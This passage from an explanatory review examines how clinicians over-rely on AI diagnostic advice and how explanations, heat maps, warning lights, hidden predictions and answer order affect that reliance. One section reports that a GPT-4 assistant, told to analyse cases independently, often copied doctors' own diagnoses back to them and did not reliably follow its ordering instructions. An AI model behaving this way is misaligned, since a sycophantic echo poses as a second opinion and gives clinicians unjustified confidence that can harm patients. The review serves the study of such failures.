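If we treat these probabilities as shares of cases, the under-reliance rate fell from about 25% to 12%, and the over-reliance rate rose from about 64% to 79%. Their sum was about 90% both times. Explanations therefore led students to follow more advice but did not make them better at choosing which advice to follow.

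Khanna and colleagues argue that language models produce equally convincing explanations for right and wrong answers. They assume this in their mathematical model, and the figures in the table are consistent with it. Explanations also raised students' confidence in their final answers by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale when the AI was right and by 4.6 points when it was wrong.

The students already trusted the AI too much without explanations. Khanna and colleagues calculated how accurate each student must have thought the AI was from how far her probabilities moved. When the advice was right, the average was 88.2% with explanations and 83.9% without. The abstract's claim that doctors treat explained AI as 15.2 points more accurate than it is comes from the 88.2% figure, so explanations account for only about 4 of the 15 points.

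Some students saw GPT-4o's advice as probabilities, such as 70% for one answer and 30% for another. Khanna and colleagues conclude that this format made explanations more harmful, because when the advice was wrong, adding an explanation lowered these students' scores by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points for students who saw a single recommendation. But among students given explanations, those who saw probabilities still scored higher on wrong advice (11.6% against 7.3%), and their scores fell further because they had started higher.

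The paper also proposes showing explanations only to less competent doctors, and estimates that this would gain 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 points from showing them to everyone. However, the 4.7 points are the average gain among the half of the students who would get explanations. Averaged over all students, the gain would be about 2.3 points, which is less than the gain from showing explanations to everyone.

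In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to answer questions with correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. The misleading explanations significantly lowered accuracy, but the correct ones did not significantly raise it. Students who saw misleading explanations were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

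Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026) write in an editorial on the trial, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, that the students had not yet begun clinical training. The students answered 25 multiple-choice questions of the kind used in US medical licensing exams. The comparison group had no help from a language model, so the harm may have come from the wrong advice itself as well as from the persuasive reasons for it. To separate the two, the trial would have needed a group that saw the wrong answers without reasons.

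### Fewer errors after heat maps

The mammography study by Pesapane and colleagues provides the best evidence that heat maps can reduce over-reliance. According to AuntMinnieEurope, six breast radiologists read 200 examinations three times, at least a month apart. They read first without AI, then with the AI's suggested category, and finally with the category and a heat map. The researchers secretly raised or lowered 30% of the suggestions by one category.

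Each radiologist therefore saw 60 altered suggestions in each round with AI, half before making her own decision and half after. Researchers counted it as automation bias when she followed an altered suggestion she had seen before deciding, and as anchoring when she changed a correct first reading to match an altered suggestion.

| | AI alone | AI with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
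| Anchoring | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

These are large reductions, although the statistically adjusted result for automation bias is smaller. It corresponds roughly to a fall from 36% to 24%.

The heat maps always came last, so practice may explain part of the improvement. By the final round, the radiologists were reading each examination for the third time and had already worked with a tool that was wrong at least 30% of the time. Nobody had told them that some suggestions were altered, but they may have noticed that some looked odd. In the life-support experiments, people became more careful after a single failure. A second group that read the examinations twice with AI suggestions but no heat maps would have shown how much of the improvement came from practice.

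The way the researchers planted the errors may also have helped radiologists notice them. If the researchers changed the suggested category but kept the original heat map, a radiologist could have noticed a mismatch, such as a faint patch of colour with a suspicious category. A real error would be harder to notice this way, because the category and the map would both come from the same faulty analysis.

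Greater wariness of the tool could also explain why the radiologists followed fewer wrong suggestions. They do not appear to have rejected good advice wholesale, since they were right on 90.1% of the unaltered cases with AI and heat maps, compared with 86.2% without AI. But a comparison with AI without heat maps would be needed to show whether the maps helped them tell correct suggestions from wrong ones.

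### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

A language model can give much more detail than a heat map. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested how the form of an explanation affected 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of experience. Each radiologist typed diagnoses for 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Every case included a CT or MRI scan and a short history.

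One group had no AI. The others had advice from GPT-4, a model from 2023, in one of three forms:

- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a brief justification
- a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a plain diagnosis, and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw a list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors find and correct GPT-4's errors. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 (or, for the list, its first suggestion).

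| GPT-4's diagnosis | Its explanation | Plain diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists rejected more errors when they saw GPT-4's reasoning than when they saw the list, but about as many as when they saw a plain diagnosis. When the diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, they agreed with GPT-4 in 30.4% of readings with the reasoning and 30.6% with the plain diagnosis. The clearest advantage of the reasoning over the plain diagnosis was that radiologists more often accepted correct advice that came with a faulty explanation.

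Following more right advice and no more wrong advice may not show better discrimination here, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It was right on 16 of the 20 cases with reasoning and 15 without, and the wrong diagnoses did not all fall on the same cases, so the columns partly compare different patients. The radiologists also gave no diagnosis before seeing the advice, and they would sometimes have agreed with GPT-4 without it.

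Spitzer and colleagues tried two ways of removing the effect of GPT-4's changed answers. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, the reasoning group still did better than the others. When they included only cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong, the reasoning group had no significant advantage. They point out that this comparison excludes cases where the AI made more difference.

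The list produced the worst over-reliance, even though doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses to avoid fixing on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, so doctors stop looking for other diagnoses. Length is unlikely to explain the difference, because the list and the reasoning were both about 200 words.

### The same explanation for patients and doctors

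*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations for people with different amounts of medical knowledge. (The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*.) In the first experiment, 623 members of the public decided whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them.

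Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can analyse images. The table shows how much the AI changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
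| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. In every row, the loss is about 1.6 or 1.7 times the gain. Like Khanna's students, these participants seem to have followed more advice without getting better at judging it. Because the AI was right on five photographs out of six, the written explanations still produced the largest average gain, 7.7 points.

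An image-recognition model made the predictions, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for both the correct and the incorrect ones. Xu and colleagues describe an unusual but harmless mole that the image-recognition model called a melanoma. GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves did not match, which is a standard warning sign of melanoma. It rarely invented features, but it often cited warning signs that were only partly present or hard to see.

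In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors diagnosed many different skin conditions from photographs. Wrong AI predictions barely changed their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Xu, quoted in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026), says the results differ because doctors already have a diagnosis in mind and compare the explanation with what they know, while people without training use the explanation to form an opinion.

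That account is plausible, but the doctors' results are weak evidence for it. Their first choice of diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. A doctor who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed the AI's error without lowering the score. To show that the doctors resisted the AI, the researchers would have to report how often the doctors adopted its wrong answers.

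The doctors also failed to use much of the good advice. With AI, their first choice was right about a third of the time, although the AI was right on roughly four photographs in five. The correct disease was among their three suggestions about 60% of the time, up from 16%, so many doctors were probably cautious and listed the AI's answer second or third.

Written explanations raised the doctors' accuracy by 17.7 points, the least of any format, and a prediction alone raised it the most. The 8-point gap between the two was not statistically significant. The doctors' confidence tracked their accuracy better with written explanations than without AI, so explanations may have helped them recognise when they were unsure, even though they did not improve accuracy more than a prediction alone.

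Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the doctors did. This comparison is better than the one with the public because both groups did the same task. However, the researchers classed people as deferential if they were right only on photographs the AI had got right. Someone who never followed the AI but found the other photographs too difficult would be classed the same way, so the measure does not separate deference from lack of skill.

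### What an explanation lets the reader check

The results are easier to reconcile if we consider what readers could check in each explanation, how much work checking took and whether they knew enough to do it. This is an interpretation, because none of these medical experiments varied how easy the explanations were to check. It follows from the cost-benefit account of over-reliance, in which explanations help only if they make checking much easier. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) similarly argues that explanations rarely help people and AI together outperform either alone because they rarely let people verify the AI's answer.

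An explanation can be easy to check and still not show whether the advice is right. Anyone can look at the mole in Xu's example and confirm that its halves don't match, but many harmless moles are uneven too. In the mazes that Vasconcelos and colleagues used, by contrast, a highlighted path that crossed a wall had to be wrong. In the checking rule's terms, GPT-4V's explanation reduced the time a check takes (c) without improving the public's chance of detecting an error (d). The check may even have done harm by making a wrong answer look confirmed.

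*Fool Me Once?* (2024), an experiment with written explanations and heat maps for chest X-rays, supports this distinction. Explanations helped people when the explanation and the AI's advice were both right or both wrong. A correct explanation misled people into agreeing with wrong advice, and an explanation full of errors made them do worse when the advice was right. Making explanations more accurate is therefore not enough, because an accurate description of a shadow on the lung can make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

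The same reasoning suggests that a heat map lets a reader see at a glance when the AI has based its answer on the wrong part of the image, as some of Jabbour's biased models did. But if the AI finds the right cluster of specks and misjudges how dangerous they are, the map will highlight the right place and may reassure her. A heat map also offers little help with a cancer the AI has missed altogether.

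By this reasoning, heat maps should not have helped much in Pesapane's study, where the altered suggestions misstated how suspicious a finding was, not its location. The large improvement is another reason to suspect that practice, or a mismatch between the altered category and the map, contributed. The maps may also have made radiologists look again at the relevant area and judge it for themselves, which would help with any error they had the skill to recognise.

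Step-by-step reasoning gives a radiologist more to check. If GPT-4's explanation includes a mass behind the right eye, she can look for it on the scan, and if it includes a claim that a disease usually spreads to the liver, she can compare that with what she knows. She should treat these statements only as claims about the patient, since Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A list of five diagnoses takes more work to verify, because she has to compare each one with the scan and think about what the list leaves out.

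Knowledge matters too, but it doesn't guarantee protection. In Khanna's experiment, explanations did the most damage to students who had first chosen the right answer. Some had probably guessed, and others may have known the answer without being able to say what was wrong with the argument against it. An explanation that supports only one answer doesn't help them find the flaw. By contrast, Srinivasan and Thomason gave doctors with high trust counter-explanations that offered reasons to doubt the AI.

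Researchers could test this interpretation by giving all clinicians the same diagnoses and varying only the evidence attached to them. One group might read that a patient's blood results suggest kidney failure, while another reads the same sentence with the results highlighted in the record. The planted errors should include some that contradict the highlighted results and some that are consistent with them. If checking explains the benefit, highlighting should reduce over-reliance only on the errors that contradict the results. If clinicians trust advice more just because it comes with evidence, highlighting should make them follow more errors of both kinds.

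## Experiments on warnings, hidden predictions and the order of work

Explanations usually accompany all of an AI's advice, right or wrong. A warning system is meant to flag the recommendations most likely to be wrong, so that clinicians know where to focus. A stricter version hides those recommendations. Other designs leave the advice unchanged and alter the order of work, for example by asking the doctor for her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's advice.

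### A traffic light on each recommendation

In their first trial, Qazi and colleagues found that planted errors lowered trained doctors' scores by 14 points. They then tested a warning system in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026. Seventy-two doctors with AI training worked on six written cases. They could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each case, and three of the six recommendations contained clinically significant planted errors.

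A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. This traffic light rated the AI's advice, whereas the colours at Penda rated the clinician's notes. Doctors who saw these two cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

A copy of the trial's registry entry on the website Syfrah (2026) gives the scoring scheme. The best final diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable alternative earned 9, while each supporting finding or sensible next step earned at most one. If doctors could earn one point for supporting findings and one for opposing findings on each of their three possible diagnoses, a case was worth 30 points, and the final diagnosis made up 60% of the score. A gain of 7.6 percentage points would then equal about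 three-quarters of an extra correct diagnosis per doctor over the six cases, with a confidence interval from about 0.14 to 1.4.

In the trial's registration, the researchers explain how they planned to choose the colour. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is lower than ChatGPT's overall accuracy on the medical tests, and green only if the average is 100%. Anything in between is orange. If ChatGPT's overall accuracy were 80%, for example, the rule would work like this:

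| Ratings from the three models | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, 90%, 40% | 75% | Red |
| 95%, 95%, 60% | 83% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

In the second row, one model's confidence is low, but the doctor sees the same colour as she would if all three models had fairly high confidence. Green is also so hard to reach that many correct recommendations may come with an orange light. The researchers intended orange to keep doctors alert, but a doctor who sees it on most good advice may stop noticing it.

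A red light means only that a recommendation looks less reliable than average for ChatGPT. If the 75% in the first row is accurate and the doctor would be right 60% of the time on her own, she should still follow the advice unless she can check it.

### When the models share a mistake

The researchers say in the trial's protocol that averaging is meant to offset the overconfidence of any single model. This works only if the models tend to be wrong about different cases. Suppose each of the three models misses one error in five. If their failures are unrelated, all three will miss the same error only once in 125 times. If they always fail on the same cases, all three together will miss one error in five, the same as a single model.

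Models from different companies may make the same mistakes because they were trained on much of the same text, or because the patient's notes leave out the decisive fact. The planned panel also included GPT-5.1, which generated the advice, so one of the three models would be rating its own advice.

This overlap probably mattered little in the trial, because the researchers had inserted the errors themselves. GPT-5.1 could have spotted an inserted error if it would have reached the right diagnosis on its own. In a hospital, it would have to spot its own mistakes. The result suggests that doctors can use a warning that responds to inserted errors, but it doesn't show that the light would turn red for the errors ChatGPT makes in practice.

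### What an average gain of 7.6 points can conceal

The trial's abstract gives one average difference across all six cases. If the cues did not affect scores on the three cases with correct advice, the doctors must have gained about 15 points on the three with errors. But they could have gained 20 points on the cases with errors and lost 5 on the others, which would give almost the same average. In that case, the cues would have reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance.

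Outside the trial, if one recommendation in ten were wrong, the first pattern would raise the average score by about 1.5 points. The second would lower it by 2.5, because doctors would lose 5 points on each of nine cases for every one on which they gained 20. The registration includes a plan to compare the effect of the cues across colours, which would help show which pattern occurred.

The trial also can't separate the effects of the two cues. The overall accuracy figure was the same for every case, so doctors couldn't have used it to tell which recommendations to doubt. It could still have raised their scores by making them more sceptical of all the advice, since scepticism helps when half of the recommendations are wrong. Separating the cues would take four groups of doctors, shown the figure alone, the light alone, both or neither. Comparing the first two groups would come close to the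 missing comparison between teaching overall accuracy and teaching specific failures, although a light marks the doubtful cases without teaching doctors to recognise them.

### Hiding the predictions most likely to be wrong

In selective prediction, the software withholds any prediction it rates as unreliable and leaves the decision to the clinician. This keeps her from following that prediction, which she could still do if the software showed it with a warning. Researchers who simulate the benefits of selective prediction usually assume that, when a prediction is withheld, she will decide as she would have without any AI.

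Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure, judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease), and chose treatments. A patient could have any combination of the three conditions, or none.

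Each clinician judged three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI gave a separate score for each disease. Half of the six patients had at least one score from a set of 28 that the researchers had chosen because nearly all of them were wrong. One group of clinicians saw these scores. For the other group, the software replaced them with the message "the model defers to you" but still displayed the remaining scores for the same patient. The table shows how clinicians did on the diseases whose scores were in the set of 28.

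| | No AI | Unreliable scores shown | Unreliable scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses that were correct | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Diagnosed a disease the patient did not have | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed a disease the patient had | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Hiding the scores restored nearly all of the accuracy that clinicians lost when they saw them. But compared with working without AI, clinicians diagnosed fewer diseases that weren't there and missed more that were. The increase in missed diagnoses could be due to chance, but clinicians also withheld treatment 35% more often from patients who needed it, a statistically significant increase.

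The two error rates added up to 66% without AI and 67% with the scores hidden, so hiding the scores left clinicians about as good at telling sick patients from healthy ones as they were without AI, but more inclined to answer "no". With the unreliable scores shown, the sum was 87%, so those scores made clinicians worse at telling the two apart.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to this kind of shift, because the shift's effect on accuracy depends on how common the disease is. If only 10% of patients had the disease and the error rates stayed the same, accuracy would be about 77% with the scores hidden, compared with about 72% without AI. A hospital that measured only accuracy would conclude that clinicians did better with the scores hidden than without AI, even though they were missing more disease.

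### How clinicians read a blank

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the blank to mean the disease was absent. Before starting, clinicians in this group had to confirm they understood that the AI was giving no prediction, but they may not have kept this in mind. The British screening radiologists may have reasoned similarly when they dismissed cancers the AI had not marked.

Another possible explanation is that the scores still on the screen drew attention to the other diseases. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and a blank for pneumonia may settle on heart failure because it comes to mind more easily. This could not happen in an earlier study by Bondi and colleagues, in which people looked for animals in photographs and the AI gave either its whole answer or nothing. Withholding answers in that study reduced the harm from wrong ones.

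Jabbour and colleagues also found that clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the AI withheld a score (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI). They suggest that clinicians may have reasoned more slowly and made more mistakes as a result. Unlike the other two explanations, this one doesn't explain why the mistakes went in one direction.

The three patients without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could explain some of the difference between unaided and aided work. The comparison between the two AI groups is more reliable because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random.

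A larger limitation is that the researchers chose which scores to hide by looking at the correct answers. Only about 10% of the hidden scores were right, compared with 91% of the displayed ones. Real software has to estimate which of its predictions are reliable, so it would hide some good ones and display some bad ones. Clinicians might also trust a bad prediction more if they believed the software had already hidden the doubtful ones. This experiment could not detect that effect, because the analysis covered only the unreliable set.

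Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training than doctors, seemed to gain the most from having unreliable scores hidden. Seeing those scores lowered their accuracy by 21 percentage points, and hiding them restored 15. For doctors, the figures were 6 and 4. The groups were too small for a reliable comparison, but the pattern fits the other evidence that less experienced clinicians have more trouble resisting wrong advice.

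### Deciding before seeing the advice

A system can hide the AI's advice until the doctor has given her own answer. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people stop and think before they can accept an answer. Jabbour and colleagues cite *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which reported that such designs can reduce over-reliance. They also cite later work suggesting that users may need some skill in the task to benefit.

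A doctor who has already worked out her own answer saves little effort by accepting the AI's answer without checking it. For images, deciding first should also help prevent omission errors, because she has to search the whole scan before she sees the software's marks.

Having doctors write down a diagnosis before they see the AI's answer adds time for every patient, including the many for whom the AI would have been right, and may make doctors reluctant to change their diagnosis. In the simulations that Cabitza and colleagues analysed, clinicians always answered first and usually kept their answer when the AI disagreed. Answering first could therefore reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

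Deciding first does not fully protect clinicians either. Without heat maps, the radiologists in Pesapane's mammography study followed altered suggestions almost as often after a first reading as before one, although the two measures differ slightly.

### A trial of both orders

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders directly. Seventy US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. In one group, doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, they first answered using conventional resources such as medical websites, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answer.

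In both groups, the AI could also produce a table comparing the doctor's diagnoses with its own, showing where they agreed and disagreed and giving a short criticism of each diagnosis. The doctor could then ask the AI questions.

| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% | Not reported separately |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% | 631 seconds |
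| AI alone | 87% | Not applicable |

(The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be the rounded median.)

The differences between the two orders, in score (3 points) and in time, could both be due to chance. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it can't show that the orders are equally good. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the score that would affect a patient most directly, doctors who started with the AI's analysis scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval about 1 to 16 points).

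That result is expected when an AI outperforms its users. If the AI scores 87% and doctors score 75%, an order of work that leads doctors to adopt more of its answers will tend to raise their scores, even if they can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. Deciding first might work better with a less accurate AI, or one whose errors doctors could catch. The trial provides little evidence about over-reliance because it had no planted errors, and Everett and colleagues did not report separately how doctors handled right and wrong advice.

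When doctors in the group that answered first revised their work with AI, the part of the score covering the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, usually by one point out of four. Some of the improvement may have come from simply looking at the case again. No group revised its answers without AI to test this, and the 75% for conventional resources is the average of these same doctors' first answers.

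Everett and colleagues contrast their results with the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases and found no significant benefit from ordinary GPT-4. They attribute the improvement to how they adapted the AI to work with doctors. That is plausible, but their participants also had more experience with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

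### When the AI copies the doctor

Doctors in the group that answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to ignore those answers and analyse the case independently, but it did not always do so.

Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 cases to see how often all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis. This happened in 48% of cases when the doctor had answered first and in 3% when the AI had. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. They looked for this pattern only after the trial, and the sample was small, but the difference in diagnoses is too large to dismiss easily.

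They link it to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Developers often train these models on human ratings of their answers, and people may give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

When an AI copies a doctor's diagnosis, its answer looks like a second opinion but gives her no new evidence. Almost all the doctors in both groups reported that the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their own diagnoses. Some of that extra confidence was unjustified where the AI had echoed what they wrote.

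Software could avoid the problem by holding back the doctor's answer until the model has finished its own analysis. In this trial, the doctors pasted everything in together. The comparison table was also missing in about 10% of the cases in which the doctor went first, so instructions to the model did not reliably enforce the order of work.

Agreement can also make clinicians more confident without leading them to look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read a mammogram, saw the AI's output, and gave reasons for any revisions. When they changed the category, some said the AI had shown them something they had overlooked, while others said they trusted it more than their own judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. People don't always describe their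 own reasoning accurately, but these accounts suggest that reading the image before seeing the AI's output doesn't guarantee a careful second look.

### How junior and senior clinicians check

Some software is designed to make checking part of the work by giving clinicians easy access to the patient data behind each prediction. This is especially useful for predictions about the future, where there may be no mark on an image to inspect. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested one such system, AICare, with 16 clinicians. Kidney specialists used it to assess patients with end-stage kidney disease, and obstetricians used it to assess the risk of premature birth.

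AICare plots how a patient's estimated risk has changed from visit to visit. A list beside the graph shows the measurements that contributed most to the estimate, and the clinician can open any of them to see its history. The system also compares the patient with others and gives a recommendation written by a language model. During its development, clinicians rejected a single risk score because it didn't show how the illness had progressed.

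All 16 clinicians worked both with and without AICare. With it, they reported less mental effort and more confidence, but their accuracy was about the same. Greater confidence without greater accuracy may mean that the clinicians had become too sure of themselves. With so few participants, though, the study could have missed a real rise or fall in accuracy.

Its most useful finding is that senior clinicians explored the data more and used it to challenge the AI's reasoning, which Zhu and colleagues call adversarial verification. Junior clinicians interacted with the system less and used it mainly to organise their own analysis. Seniors also took slightly longer with AICare, though the overall difference in time was not statistically significant.

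So making the evidence available doesn't ensure that the people who most need to check it will do so. A senior kidney specialist may recognize that a falling blood protein level has a harmless explanation and look for it, while a junior colleague may see the same measurement at the top of the list and start there. She may learn a sensible way to approach such patients, but if the AI has highlighted the wrong measurement, her analysis will start from the same mistake. The software could prompt her to check, for example, whether a recent change in treatment explains the result. Zhu and colleagues did not test that kind of prompt.

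### Doubt, decisive findings and links to the record

A language model's answer can show the doctor where to check. For example, if an AI suggests that a breathless patient has a blood clot in the lung, it could put the probability at 70%, state that a clear scan of the lung arteries would make a clot very unlikely, and link "low oxygen" to the measurement in the patient's record.

Each of these features affects a different part of the checking rule, q × d × L > c. A stated probability, if accurate, shows the doctor how likely the advice is to be wrong (q). Naming a finding that would overturn the diagnosis raises the chance that a check exposes a mistake (d). A link to the record reduces the time a check takes (c). All three therefore look promising, but the evidence on citations shows that features meant to help doctors check can also make them more trusting.

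In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions alone and then with help from a language model. The model raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors also judged whether the sources cited with each answer supported it. The table shows the error rates implied by the study's figures:

| | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
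|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice (under-reliance) | 66% | 23% |
| Followed wrong advice (over-reliance) | 8% | 65% |
| Sum | 74% | 88% |

Doctors accepted far more of both the right and the wrong advice when it came with a supporting citation. The sum of their error rates rose, so they were worse at telling right advice from wrong. Written explanations also led the medical students in Khanna's study to follow more of both.

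The doctors did not see supporting citations at random, so the table doesn't prove that citations caused the difference. A doctor who found an answer convincing may have been more willing to decide that its sources supported it. The questions with well-supported answers may also have differed from the rest. A firmer test would show some doctors the answers with sources and other doctors the same answers without them.

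Even a sound citation to a guideline may confirm only that a drug treats pneumonia, leaving open the main question of whether this patient has it. A link to the patient's record addresses that question more directly. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, one doctor noticed that the AI had described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold of 100.4°F (38°C). The AI corrected itself when the doctor pointed this out. A link from the word "fever" to the temperature would have let any reader catch the mistake in seconds, but it wouldn't expose a wrong explanation for a real fever.

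Doctors respond to faults they notice in an AI's reasoning. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), they judged the visible reasoning of GPT-o3, a tool-using model, and ranked its final answer against two alternatives. They rejected the reasoning in 50 cases because it was circular or contained invented facts, and ranked the answer second or third in 49 of them. They preferred GPT-o3's reasoning in 265 cases, but ranked its answer first in only 58% of those.

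Doctors thus used visible reasoning more consistently to reject answers than to accept them. Rejecting answers because of bad reasoning improves reliance only if bad reasoning usually leads to bad answers. The doctors in this study still trusted some wrong answers and distrusted some right ones. By contrast, the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment usually accepted correct diagnoses despite faulty step-by-step reasoning. They may have overlooked the faults or had other reasons to know the diagnosis was right.

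### Training a model to state its doubt accurately

A stated probability helps only if it is calibrated, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. In principle, developers can reward a model for this with a scoring rule. Suppose a model states a probability p that its answer is right, and the true chance is q. If the penalty is the square of the gap between p and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the average penalty is:

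q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The average penalty is lowest when p equals q. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, while claiming certainty gives 0.30. Training a model to minimise the penalty therefore rewards accurate reports of its uncertainty.

A model that is right 80% of the time could state 80% for every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but a doctor wouldn't know which answers to check. The scoring rule also rewards a model for separating safe answers from doubtful ones. Stating 80% every time gives an average penalty of 0.16. If the model could correctly rate half of its answers at 100% and the other half at 60%, the penalty would fall to 0.12.

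Training on people's ratings may have the opposite effect if people prefer confident or agreeable answers. A developer could also reward a model when readers correctly judge whether its answers are right, which would favour reasoning that people can check. Some readers would have to know medicine, and some answers would have to be wrong. Otherwise the training might reward reasoning that is merely persuasive.

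None of the trials described here gave clinicians a model trained in this way. Everett and colleagues changed only GPT-4's instructions, without training it further, and they suggest that future systems could benefit from well-calibrated confidence. Qazi and colleagues took their ratings from existing models and added them to the advice.

Clinicians would also have to act on the model's stated doubt, which the less experienced pathologists in Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues' study failed to do. A trial of a better-calibrated model would therefore need a comparison group that sees the same answers without the probabilities. It would also need enough wrong answers to show whether doctors who see the probabilities reject more wrong answers without also rejecting more right ones.
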